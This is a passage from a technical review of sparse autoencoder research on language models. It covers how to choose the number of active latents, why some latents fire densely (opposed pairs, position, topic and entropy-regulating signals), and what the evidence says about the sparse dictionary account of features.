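On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and at an L0 of 7.6 for the autoencoders with 25 latents. It was still lowest at roughly the right L0 when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. JumpReLU autoencoders gave similar results. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, so at least on simple data, they can come close to the correct L0 without a precisely chosen penalty.

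Using the score requires training autoencoders at many values of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise the score, which worked very well on synthetic data but required a lot of tuning on language models. Any such method should start with a high L0 and lower it, since the damage from too low an L0 can be permanent.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* trained one autoencoder with two losses, one for a low L0 and one for a high L0. On data with a true L0 of 5, combining losses for 4 and 8 active latents recovered the true features perfectly, but only when the loss for 8 had 20 times the weight of the loss for 4.

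### Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared the score with results on over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a simple classifier can detect a concept in a text from only a few latents, such as 16.

In both models, the score was high at very low L0, fell steeply as L0 increased, and levelled off at an L0 of around 200. Probing accuracy peaked near this elbow. Above the elbow, Llama's score had a clear minimum, but the score in layer 5 of Gemma stayed almost flat over a wide range, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

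Most of the published autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked have an L0 below 100. McDougall and colleagues recommend an L0 of 30 to 60 for most uses of their Gemma 3 suite. If the estimate of about 200 is right and extends to other models, most researchers have been studying latents that mix features. This could partly explain why adjusting single latents to steer a model's behaviour often works poorly.

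The researchers also measured how strongly training activations project onto each dictionary direction in layer 12 of Gemma. A latent for a single feature should have projections near zero on most inputs, while one that mixes many features should often have large positive or negative projections. The distribution of projections was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was even narrower around zero, but a large second group of projections was above 10.

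They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, because the best threshold may vary between features and BatchTopK applies the same one to all latents. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which would explain why it did much better on probing tasks at high L0. So even if each latent has a correct threshold, no single L0 guarantees that all the latents are correct.

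### How strong is the evidence?

The argument against a very low L0 is stronger than the argument for any particular value. The theorems show that mixing lowers the error when too few latents can be active. Both language models also have higher scores and worse probing results at low L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two earlier studies that also found worse performance on practical tasks there.

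The value of 200 is less certain. The researchers recommend using the elbow of the curve rather than its minimum because the elbow matches the peak in probing performance. In layer 5 of Gemma, the score alone would allow a much wider range. The score is also unreliable at high L0, where it sometimes stays low even though probing performance gets worse. The researchers therefore suggest using it alongside other tests, mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong.

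The score also depends on how real features are arranged. In the synthetic data, feature directions are perpendicular or overlap at random. If related features in a language model, such as those for different breeds of dog, have similar directions, a correct dictionary would contain many overlapping pairs, and an incorrect dictionary might get the lowest score. All the synthetic experiments also assume that each feature has a single direction, which may not be true of every feature in a real model.

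Probing is an indirect check because it tests whether latents are useful for detecting concepts that people have labelled, not whether they match the model's own features. Such benchmarks can also be noisy. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a standard set of tests for autoencoders and recommended dropping two of them. It also found that results on the others varied more between repeated runs on the same autoencoder than people had assumed.

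### Larger synthetic datasets

A language model probably represents far more than fifty features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses generated data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. The features' frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. The features also overlap in direction, and their activity is correlated.

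The autoencoders had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the researchers assumed that this is also the case for real autoencoders. They trained five designs with an L0 between 15 and 45, and matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its matched feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 only if both are perfect.

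Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. The researchers consider 25 a good setting for most designs. This is below 34, which makes sense because three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. But no L0 gave nearly perfect latents. The highest F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels. The right L0 had been enough to recover every feature in the 50-feature data, but it was not enough in this data, which has hierarchies, overlapping directions and more features than there are latents.

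The results also confirm that reconstruction is a poor guide to the quality of latents. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 scores despite poor reconstructions. They must reconstruct the input not only from their full dictionary but also from just its first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what is left of the input. They reconstructed the input best, but their latents were poor. As the overlap between features increased, these autoencoders explained more of the variance while their latents got worse.

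These data are still a simplification. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the researchers had to guess the settings. The features are also linear by design, which should make them easier for an autoencoder to find.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found much worse results in a separate synthetic test, which used 3,200 true features and counted how many had a closely matching latent. In one version of the data, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. The latter three designs still explained about 71% of the variance. The paper attributes TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active latents for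 each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. If so, the average L0 isn't the only aspect of sparsity that matters, because TopK and BatchTopK can have the same average.

The best L0 may also depend on what the autoencoder is for. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used latents to adjust for properties of a text that could distort estimates of cause and effect. The study compared 8, 16, 32 and 64 active latents in a dictionary of 128. Fewer active latents generally gave more accurate estimates, but more active latents gave more reliable margins of error, so the study advises choosing the number according to which matters more. A true L0 could still exist, because a set of latents can be useful for statistical adjustment even if none of them matches a single feature.

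## Why do some latents fire on a large share of tokens?

Training a sparse autoencoder keeps most latents at zero on any given token, but some latents still fire often. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and some are active on nearly half. By their figures, about 105 of the 16,384 latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. That is less than 1% of the dictionary, but at least 10 of the latents active on an average token are dense.

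Even with a sparsity penalty, a latent can fire on a large share of tokens if the activation vectors vary a lot along its direction, because firing can then reduce the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds.

There are two main explanations for dense latents. One is that they are artefacts of training and don't correspond to anything in the language model. Gao and colleagues suspected this of some dense latents in GPT-2. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the company's researchers had also often assumed dense activations were uninterpretable noise.

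The other explanation is that some of the language model's signals, such as position in the text, are present on most tokens. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) described the question as open and presented evidence that dense latents reflect real signals. Sun and colleagues later argued more fully for this explanation. If they are right, removing dense latents hides part of what the model represents, and a dictionary of sparse features can't describe the whole activation vector.

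### Dense latents in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in several autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens. The two densest latents were the same in every autoencoder. One was active on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text. The other was active on about 35% and was more active earlier in the text, excluding the first token.

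The third densest latent, active on about 30% of tokens, responded most strongly to the first token of a text, usually with an activation between 14.6 and 14.8. But only 1 in 64 tokens (1.6%) is a first token, so about 95% of this latent's activations must come from other tokens. Those activations were much weaker and had no recognisable pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect they are interference from other directions.

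Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most strongly to repetition, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves. But most activations in a random sample looked unrelated to repetition. Both latents have a clear meaning when strongly active, but much of their density comes from activations that nobody has explained.

Gao and colleagues often found two latents with nearly opposite directions among the ten densest. The less dense of the two always seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that it cancelled out unwanted activations of the denser one, and that such pairs resulted from optimisation failure.

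They also found that some of the density clearly depends on the training settings. With 256 active latents per token, and especially with 512, many latents became dense and noticeably harder to interpret. GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 coordinates, so an autoencoder with that many active latents can do well by using the same high-variance directions on most tokens. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active, the average density is 25%. The large number of active latents doesn't explain why a few latents are dense when L0 is low.

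### Penalising frequent activation

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. An L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' densities, so it doesn't distinguish one dense latent from many rare ones. In 2025 they added a term that grows with the square of each density ρᵢ. In simplified form,

penalty = λ Σᵢ ρᵢ(1 + ρᵢ/ρ₀)

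The constant ρ₀ sets the density at which the new term becomes as large as the old one. With ρ₀ = 10% and λ = 1, the penalties for three sets of latents with the same total density are:

| Latents | L0 penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One active on 30% of tokens | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Three active on 10% each | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Thirty active on 1% each | 0.30 | 0.33 |

They tested the penalty on autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It removed most of the dense latents and barely changed the rest of the density histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

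To score interpretability, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The new penalty showed no clear benefit when the scores were averaged over all latents. The researchers preferred to weight each score by the latent's density, because an uninterpretable latent matters more if it is active often. With this weighting, the new penalty tended to score higher than the standard one, although Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0.

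Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement, because it might remove meaningful directions or split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The penalty favors splitting, since the table shows that it falls by half when three latents replace one. A reader of their post objected that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's features. The researchers agreed that something like this was plausible.

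McDougall and colleagues later used a strong version of the penalty in Gemma Scope 2 and eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in the suite was trained with a frequency penalty. The suite's lack of dense latents is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals. Any such signals must be split among rarer latents or left in the reconstruction error.

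Anthropic researchers examined the ten densest latents of a transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of MLP layers from their inputs. They found plausible interpretations for six, including latents for content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence is unlikely to end.

The researchers expected this transcoder, which had 30 million latents, to split dense latents into ones that fire less often. It didn't split these ten, so they suspected that all ten had some interpretable role. However, training can keep a latent in a large dictionary just because it improves predictions, whether or not people can understand it.

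### Why dense latents come in pairs

Sun and colleagues found that opposed pairs are the norm among dense latents. They gave each latent i an antipodality score, which is high if some other latent j points in the opposite direction:

sᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's row of encoder weights and dᵢ is its dictionary direction. If two latents' encoder weights have a cosine similarity of −0.95 and their dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of −0.96, the score is 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs.

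Scores rose with density, and most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. This held for JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and for a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2.

A likely reason is that latents can't be negative. Suppose every activation vector contains a direction d with strength t, which can be positive or negative. One latent can represent positive values with direction d, and another can represent negative values with direction −d:

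t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0)

If t is −3, the first latent is 0 and the second is 3, which contributes 3 × (−d) = −3d. The pair reconstructs t exactly but makes the signal look sparser than it is. The table compares the pair with a single latent that can be negative, for t normally distributed with mean zero.

| Measure | One signed latent | Two opposed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Density of each latent | 100% | 50% |
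| Average number active per token | 1 | 1 |
| Active fraction | 100% | 50% |
| Treves-Rolls measure of each latent across tokens (lower is sparser) | 0.64 | 0.32 |

L0 is the same in both cases, but each latent is half as dense. A count of latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens can therefore miss a dense signal entirely. If each latent is active only when t is more than 1.5 standard deviations from zero in its direction, the signal registers on 13% of tokens but each latent is active on only 7%, so neither counts as dense. If both latents are above the 10% threshold, the count includes the same signal twice.

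*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical analysis of the best possible autoencoder with non-negative latents. This autoencoder uses two opposed latents for a dense variable and one for a sparse variable. Two latents are enough for the dense variable even if it has a separate cluster of very high values. The paper also reports that opposed pairs disappear if latents can be negative.

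The analysis fits the observation that dense latents in Gemma Scope are active on at most about half of tokens. But this limit isn't universal. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents active on more than 90% of tokens, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found a few active on almost all samples. A signal that is nearly always positive would produce such a latent if the decoder's constant vector didn't remove the signal's average.

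*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the work of Sun and colleagues, found that most dense latents have an opposite that is never active on the same token. This fits a signed direction much better than Gao and colleagues' idea that one latent cancels the other, which requires both to be active at once. However, it doesn't show that every pair in GPT-2 works this way.

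Anthropic's researchers found no opposed pairs among the dense latents of their transcoder. The two latents with the most complementary meanings had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. One represents places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and the other represents places where it could. A transcoder's latents represent operations that MLP layers perform, so there is no particular reason for them to form pairs.

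### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the language model. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. Then they set the part of every activation vector in that subspace to zero and trained a new autoencoder on the result. As a control, they trained another autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

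The new autoencoder, trained after the dense subspace was removed, learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. If the training procedure created dense latents regardless of the data, they should have appeared in both autoencoders. The number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on a particular part of the residual stream. But the control matched only the number of latents, not the variance of the activations in the removed subspace. Dense latents probably cover directions with much more variance, so a control with equal variance would have been a stricter test. The experiment also can't distinguish one dense feature from many sparse features that share a direction, because removing the direction removes both.

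### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues therefore looked for the meaning of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. They identified six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | A latent in layer 5 that is active at the beginnings of sentences |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | A pair in layer 2, with one latent for words rich in meaning and one for names and function words |
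| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | A pair in layer 12 that separates healthcare from a press conference in one text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | A pair in layer 25 that tracks the model's uncertainty |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | A latent in layer 25 that promotes tokens beginning with R |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | An opposed pair that reconstructs most of this direction |

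The researchers identified position latents by correlating the strength of each latent's direction in the residual stream with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. One paragraph latent was unaffected by extra line breaks added only for formatting, so it seems to track actual paragraphs. It makes sense for these latents to be dense, because every token has a position.

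The test for meaningful-word latents measured how well a token's part of speech predicted whether the latent was active. Many dense latents in early layers scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that share a first letter. Of the 100 tokens the R latent affected most, 98 began with R. The latent fired on 16% of tokens, far more often than English words begin with R, so it must often fire when the next token begins with another letter. Other latents were more specific, such as one for tokens beginning with "Br", which fired on only 0.6% of tokens.

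#### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text. A pair of them in layer 12 separates healthcare from a press conference in one text, and facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such directions to track the current topic, whatever it is.

To test this, they had Gemma 2 2B continue a text, first normally and then with the residual stream pushed towards one latent in a pair or its opposite. Another language model judged which latent's earlier examples each continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering reliably changed the topic in the intended direction.

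Sun and colleagues then repeated the judgement with examples of the same latents from other texts. For the eleven pairs that responded best to steering, the judge couldn't decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This would be expected if a latent's meaning depends on the text. However, the latents could also represent an abstract property that has different effects in different texts, and they don't rule this out.

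#### Latents that regulate uncertainty

The best evidence that the model uses a dense signal comes from the nullspace latents. The model's last step multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to score every possible next token. Some directions of the stream hardly affect these scores, although the stream often has large values along them. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions with the least effect. Three quarters of these latents were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

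Directions that don't affect the scores directly can still affect predictions through the normalisation step, which divides the stream vector by its length before the model computes the scores. A large value in such a direction makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If normalisation halves the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The ranking stays the same, but entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, rises from 0.37 to 0.58.

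Sun and colleagues fixed the stream to a constant value along each nullspace latent's direction and measured the change in entropy. Some of these latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones, and entropy fell particularly strongly for latent 14325. When they also held the normalisation scale fixed, the effect became much smaller, as expected under this mechanism.

The comparison with random latents is less convincing on its own, because most of them were probably sparse and so had little effect on a typical token. The test with fixed normalisation is stronger evidence because it shows how the signal works, but it explains only some nullspace latents. Others had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers speculate that these track something else, such as attention sinks.

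### How dense latents change across layers

Dense latents in early layers mostly track position and types of words, those in middle layers track topics, and those in the last layers affect the output. The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear.

Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that latents active on more than 20% of tokens span in each layer. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ from both. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents per layer hardly overlapped between layers. Gemma Scope has a separate autoencoder for each layer, so the overlap between dense subspaces is further evidence that dense latents are not a training artefact.

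### What remains unexplained

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, even though some of the tests are lenient. For example, a latent counts as a position latent if its correlation with distance is above 0.4, which can leave most of its variation unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, but have no method for telling these apart from truly dense features.

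Even if a subspace is truly dense, the individual latents may not match the model's own signals. Suppose two signals are each present on 5% of tokens, independently of each other. A code with the correct directions has an average of 0.10 active latents per token. If we rotate the directions by 45 degrees, both latents are active whenever either signal is present, and the average rises to about 0.20, so we can find the correct directions by choosing the sparser code. But if both signals are present on every token, two latents are active either way, and we can't use sparsity to identify the correct directions.

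This mixing seems to happen in practice. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that autoencoders with different random starting weights learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents. Mixing could also explain why Sun and colleagues had trouble separating latents for sentences from latents for paragraphs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that the usual training objective favours extra directions within a subspace over a minimal set of axes. Counting dense latents is therefore a poor way to estimate the number of dense signals.

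*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that fail to recur between training runs are active less often on average than those that do. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the earlier finding, because latents that rarely fire vastly outnumber dense ones and dominate the average.

Studies also differ on whether dense latents are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability fell as density rose, McDougall and colleagues found a slight decline, and the radiology study found no correlation. Automatic labels can be misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a latent that was labelled as references to climate change but was active on over 96% of tokens.

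Almost all the detailed evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer. Opposed pairs and position latents also occur in GPT-2, but nobody has shown that the other classes are common across language models.

Whether a latent counts as dense can also depend on the language of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measured density separately for each language to find latents specific to one or a few languages. For example, a latent that is active on 60% of German tokens and nowhere else would be dense in German text, but in a collection that is 5% German it would be active on only 3% of tokens, too few to count as dense.

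## Do the measurements support a sparse dictionary account?

According to the sparse dictionary account, a network builds each activation vector from a few features out of a very large set. As a formula,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here a₁ to a_M are fixed directions, zᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input, and at most K of the M strengths are nonzero. K has to be small, and M has to be larger than d, the number of dimensions of x.

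The account can be false only if it limits both K and M. Any d independent directions can rebuild every vector if K can be as large as d, and a dictionary with a separate direction for every input needs only one at a time. With both limits and K less than d, the account holds exactly only if every activation vector lies in one of a finite number of K-dimensional subspaces. Together these take up none of the volume of the whole space, so vectors with random, normally distributed coordinates would practically never fit. Real tests have to allow some error, so their results depend on how much they allow and on what they use for comparison.

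### Why the account needs sparsity

When there are more features than dimensions, different combinations of features can produce the same vector. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, five features share two dimensions. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their directions, which are 144° apart, add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same vector, so a later layer receives the same input in both cases. This ambiguity doesn't arise if only one feature is active at a time.

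The same reasoning works for larger dictionaries. If two different codes, each with at most K active features, give the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2K directions that adds to zero. So if every set of 2K directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, each vector has at most one code with K or fewer active features, even if M is much larger than d.

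The networks that produced the pentagon compress a list of feature strengths f into x = Wf and rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀx + b). *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW show how much the features interfere with each other. In a pentagon of directions with length 1, a constant b of −0.31 cancels the interference from one active neighbour, but not from two. The pentagon stores all the features, so *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) would class it as a full representation rather than a partial one, in which the network drops some features.

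Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives the number of dimensions that sparse codes need. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish two cases. If a decoder can use any method to recover the features, a number of dimensions proportional to K log(M/K) is enough. If it has to read each feature with a single dot product, a number proportional to K² log M is enough, and it can't be much lower.

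The K² comes from interference, because the dot product for one feature also includes a small contribution from every other active feature. To keep the total error below ε with K active features, each overlap should be at most about ε/K. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about K²/ε². The table assumes a million features and leaves out the constants in both formulas, so only the growth is meaningful.

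| Active features, K | Any decoder: K ln(M/K) | Dot products: K² ln M |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 1,382 |
| 50 | 495 | 34,539 |
| 100 | 921 | 138,155 |

Both formulas grow much faster with K than with M, so the number of features a network can use at once is much more limited than the number it can store. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and an activation function to the dot product doesn't help much, so the stricter limit applies to a single network layer and to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. However, their bounds assume that every combination of K features must be readable. A network could work with fewer dimensions if the worst combinations never occurred.

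Feature directions can overlap as long as the vector that reads each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. A correct dictionary can therefore have overlapping directions, which some researchers use as a sign that latents mix features.

### Sparse neurons and sparse codes are weak evidence

The number of active neurons is weak evidence of the number of active features. Suppose 20 features are active, and each independently drives 5% of a layer's neurons. A neuron stays inactive only if none of the 20 features drives it, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of neurons are active, so the layer looks dense even if the 20 features come from a dictionary of a million.

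A sparse layer is just as ambiguous. The 2.7% of neurons active on average in T5-Base could represent 20 features that each drive about four neurons, or a single feature that drives 83. Neurons can also be sparse when the variable they represent is not. For example, each position neuron in OPT is inactive on many tokens, although every token has a position. Image networks trained on random pixels with random labels had fewer than 20% of their neurons active, although such data contain no meaningful features.

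Training would make an autoencoder's code sparse even on noise, so that sparsity isn't evidence for a sparse dictionary either. A more informative test is whether the autoencoder reconstructs activations better than it reconstructs comparable data with no sparse structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on synthetic data. To reach the same reconstruction quality, autoencoders needed a much less sparse code for normally distributed vectors than for sums of a few features. Autoencoders can therefore detect sparse structure, at least when it is as clear as in these data.

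### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Even if a network's activations have sparse structure, the network may not have learned it. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In some copies they also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

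A language model scored the latents by explaining each one and then using the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between trained and random networks. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference.

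A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Each input vector to a Pythia model is one of about 50,000 token embeddings, so the sparse dictionary account is trivially true there, with K = 1 and M far larger than d. Random weights can preserve this structure. If x = Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WA)z, which has the same code z with different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with ReLU can make data look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect explains the results for transformers.

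In the random networks, however, most latents responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore don't rule out that autoencoders find something in trained models that they wouldn't find in random ones. Their results show that average interpretability scores are poor evidence for learned features, because a latent that detects a single word is easy to explain.

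*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Across several tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones:

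| Measure | Restricted | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If the starting directions are spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the closest of 73,728 starting directions typically has a similarity of about 0.1 to any given feature. Training under the 0.8 limit could raise that similarity to at most about 0.68. An autoencoder can therefore do well on these tests without finding the right directions, so good results can't confirm the sparse dictionary account.

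### What autoencoders leave out

The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct also provides evidence. If the account is correct and the dictionary is merely too small, this error should be a sum of missing features. A linear map should then predict much of it from the original activation.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using published autoencoders. They found that the error is far from random noise. A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70% to 95% of the variance of its squared length. Large autoencoders had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

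The rest of the error, which no linear map can predict, is harder to reconcile with the sparse dictionary account. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, this nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the activations' variance at a fixed L0, even though the largest dictionaries were many times the size of the smallest. If this continues, larger dictionaries alone will never remove it. The nonlinear error also raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to the error's size.

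Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

An autoencoder's limit on L0 could cause this nonlinear error even if the activations are only a sparse sum of features. With a limited L0, the autoencoder keeps a feature when it is strong and drops it when it is weak. If it keeps a feature at strength 5 and drops it at strength 0.4, the error is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, which is not a linear function of the feature's strength. Consistent with this, the nonlinear error fell as L0 increased. Choosing the active latents with a better search algorithm barely reduced the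 error, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause. But that experiment kept L0 the same for every token, so it couldn't rule out the limit on L0.

### A version that makes predictions

The best evidence for the account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the formula at the beginning of this section and require that the strengths are non-negative and that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. They call the resulting features atomic and derive consequences that are testable without knowing what the features are.

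Their first theorem, on uniqueness, assumes that the inputs include every combination of K features, with sufficiently varied strengths. In that case, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. Any dictionary with fewer directions that does so must use at least 2K active features for some inputs.

They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both. This saves a word at first. But describing a tree without a sidewalk takes two words, the combined one and another that means "no sidewalk", so separate words are better.

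The theorem requires every combination of features to occur. This is a strong condition, because many features exclude each other and some occur only together with a more general feature. The theorem also requires an exact description, which no autoencoder achieves.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, is closer to practice. Let pᵢ be the density of feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of the densities of all features except the m most common. An autoencoder with m latents, a suitable L0 and a nearly optimal reconstruction error recovers every feature for which

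pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the autoencoder recovers more and more features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If densities fall in proportion to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem guarantees only a number of features proportional to √m. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

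The principle leads to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small autoencoder have counterparts in all larger ones.
- Autoencoders trained on different data share many latents.
- A sufficiently large autoencoder has latents for both general features and their special cases.

These predictions are risky because earlier studies found that latents often change from one run to another and that general latents split into more specific ones as dictionaries grow.

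Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find similar texts. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

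In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match by direction in all five larger autoencoders. Matching by activation pattern instead lowered the shares to 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

The test of the second prediction used autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of text. For any two collections, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. The comparison method was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. Not all of the collections were independent, but some pairs had no datasets in common.

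The third prediction also held. Latents matched both general and specific categories best in the two largest dictionaries, for places, biological species and the first letters of a text. The next table shows how often the Gemini latent for the letter "a" was active when the text began with each of four pairs of letters.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
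| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

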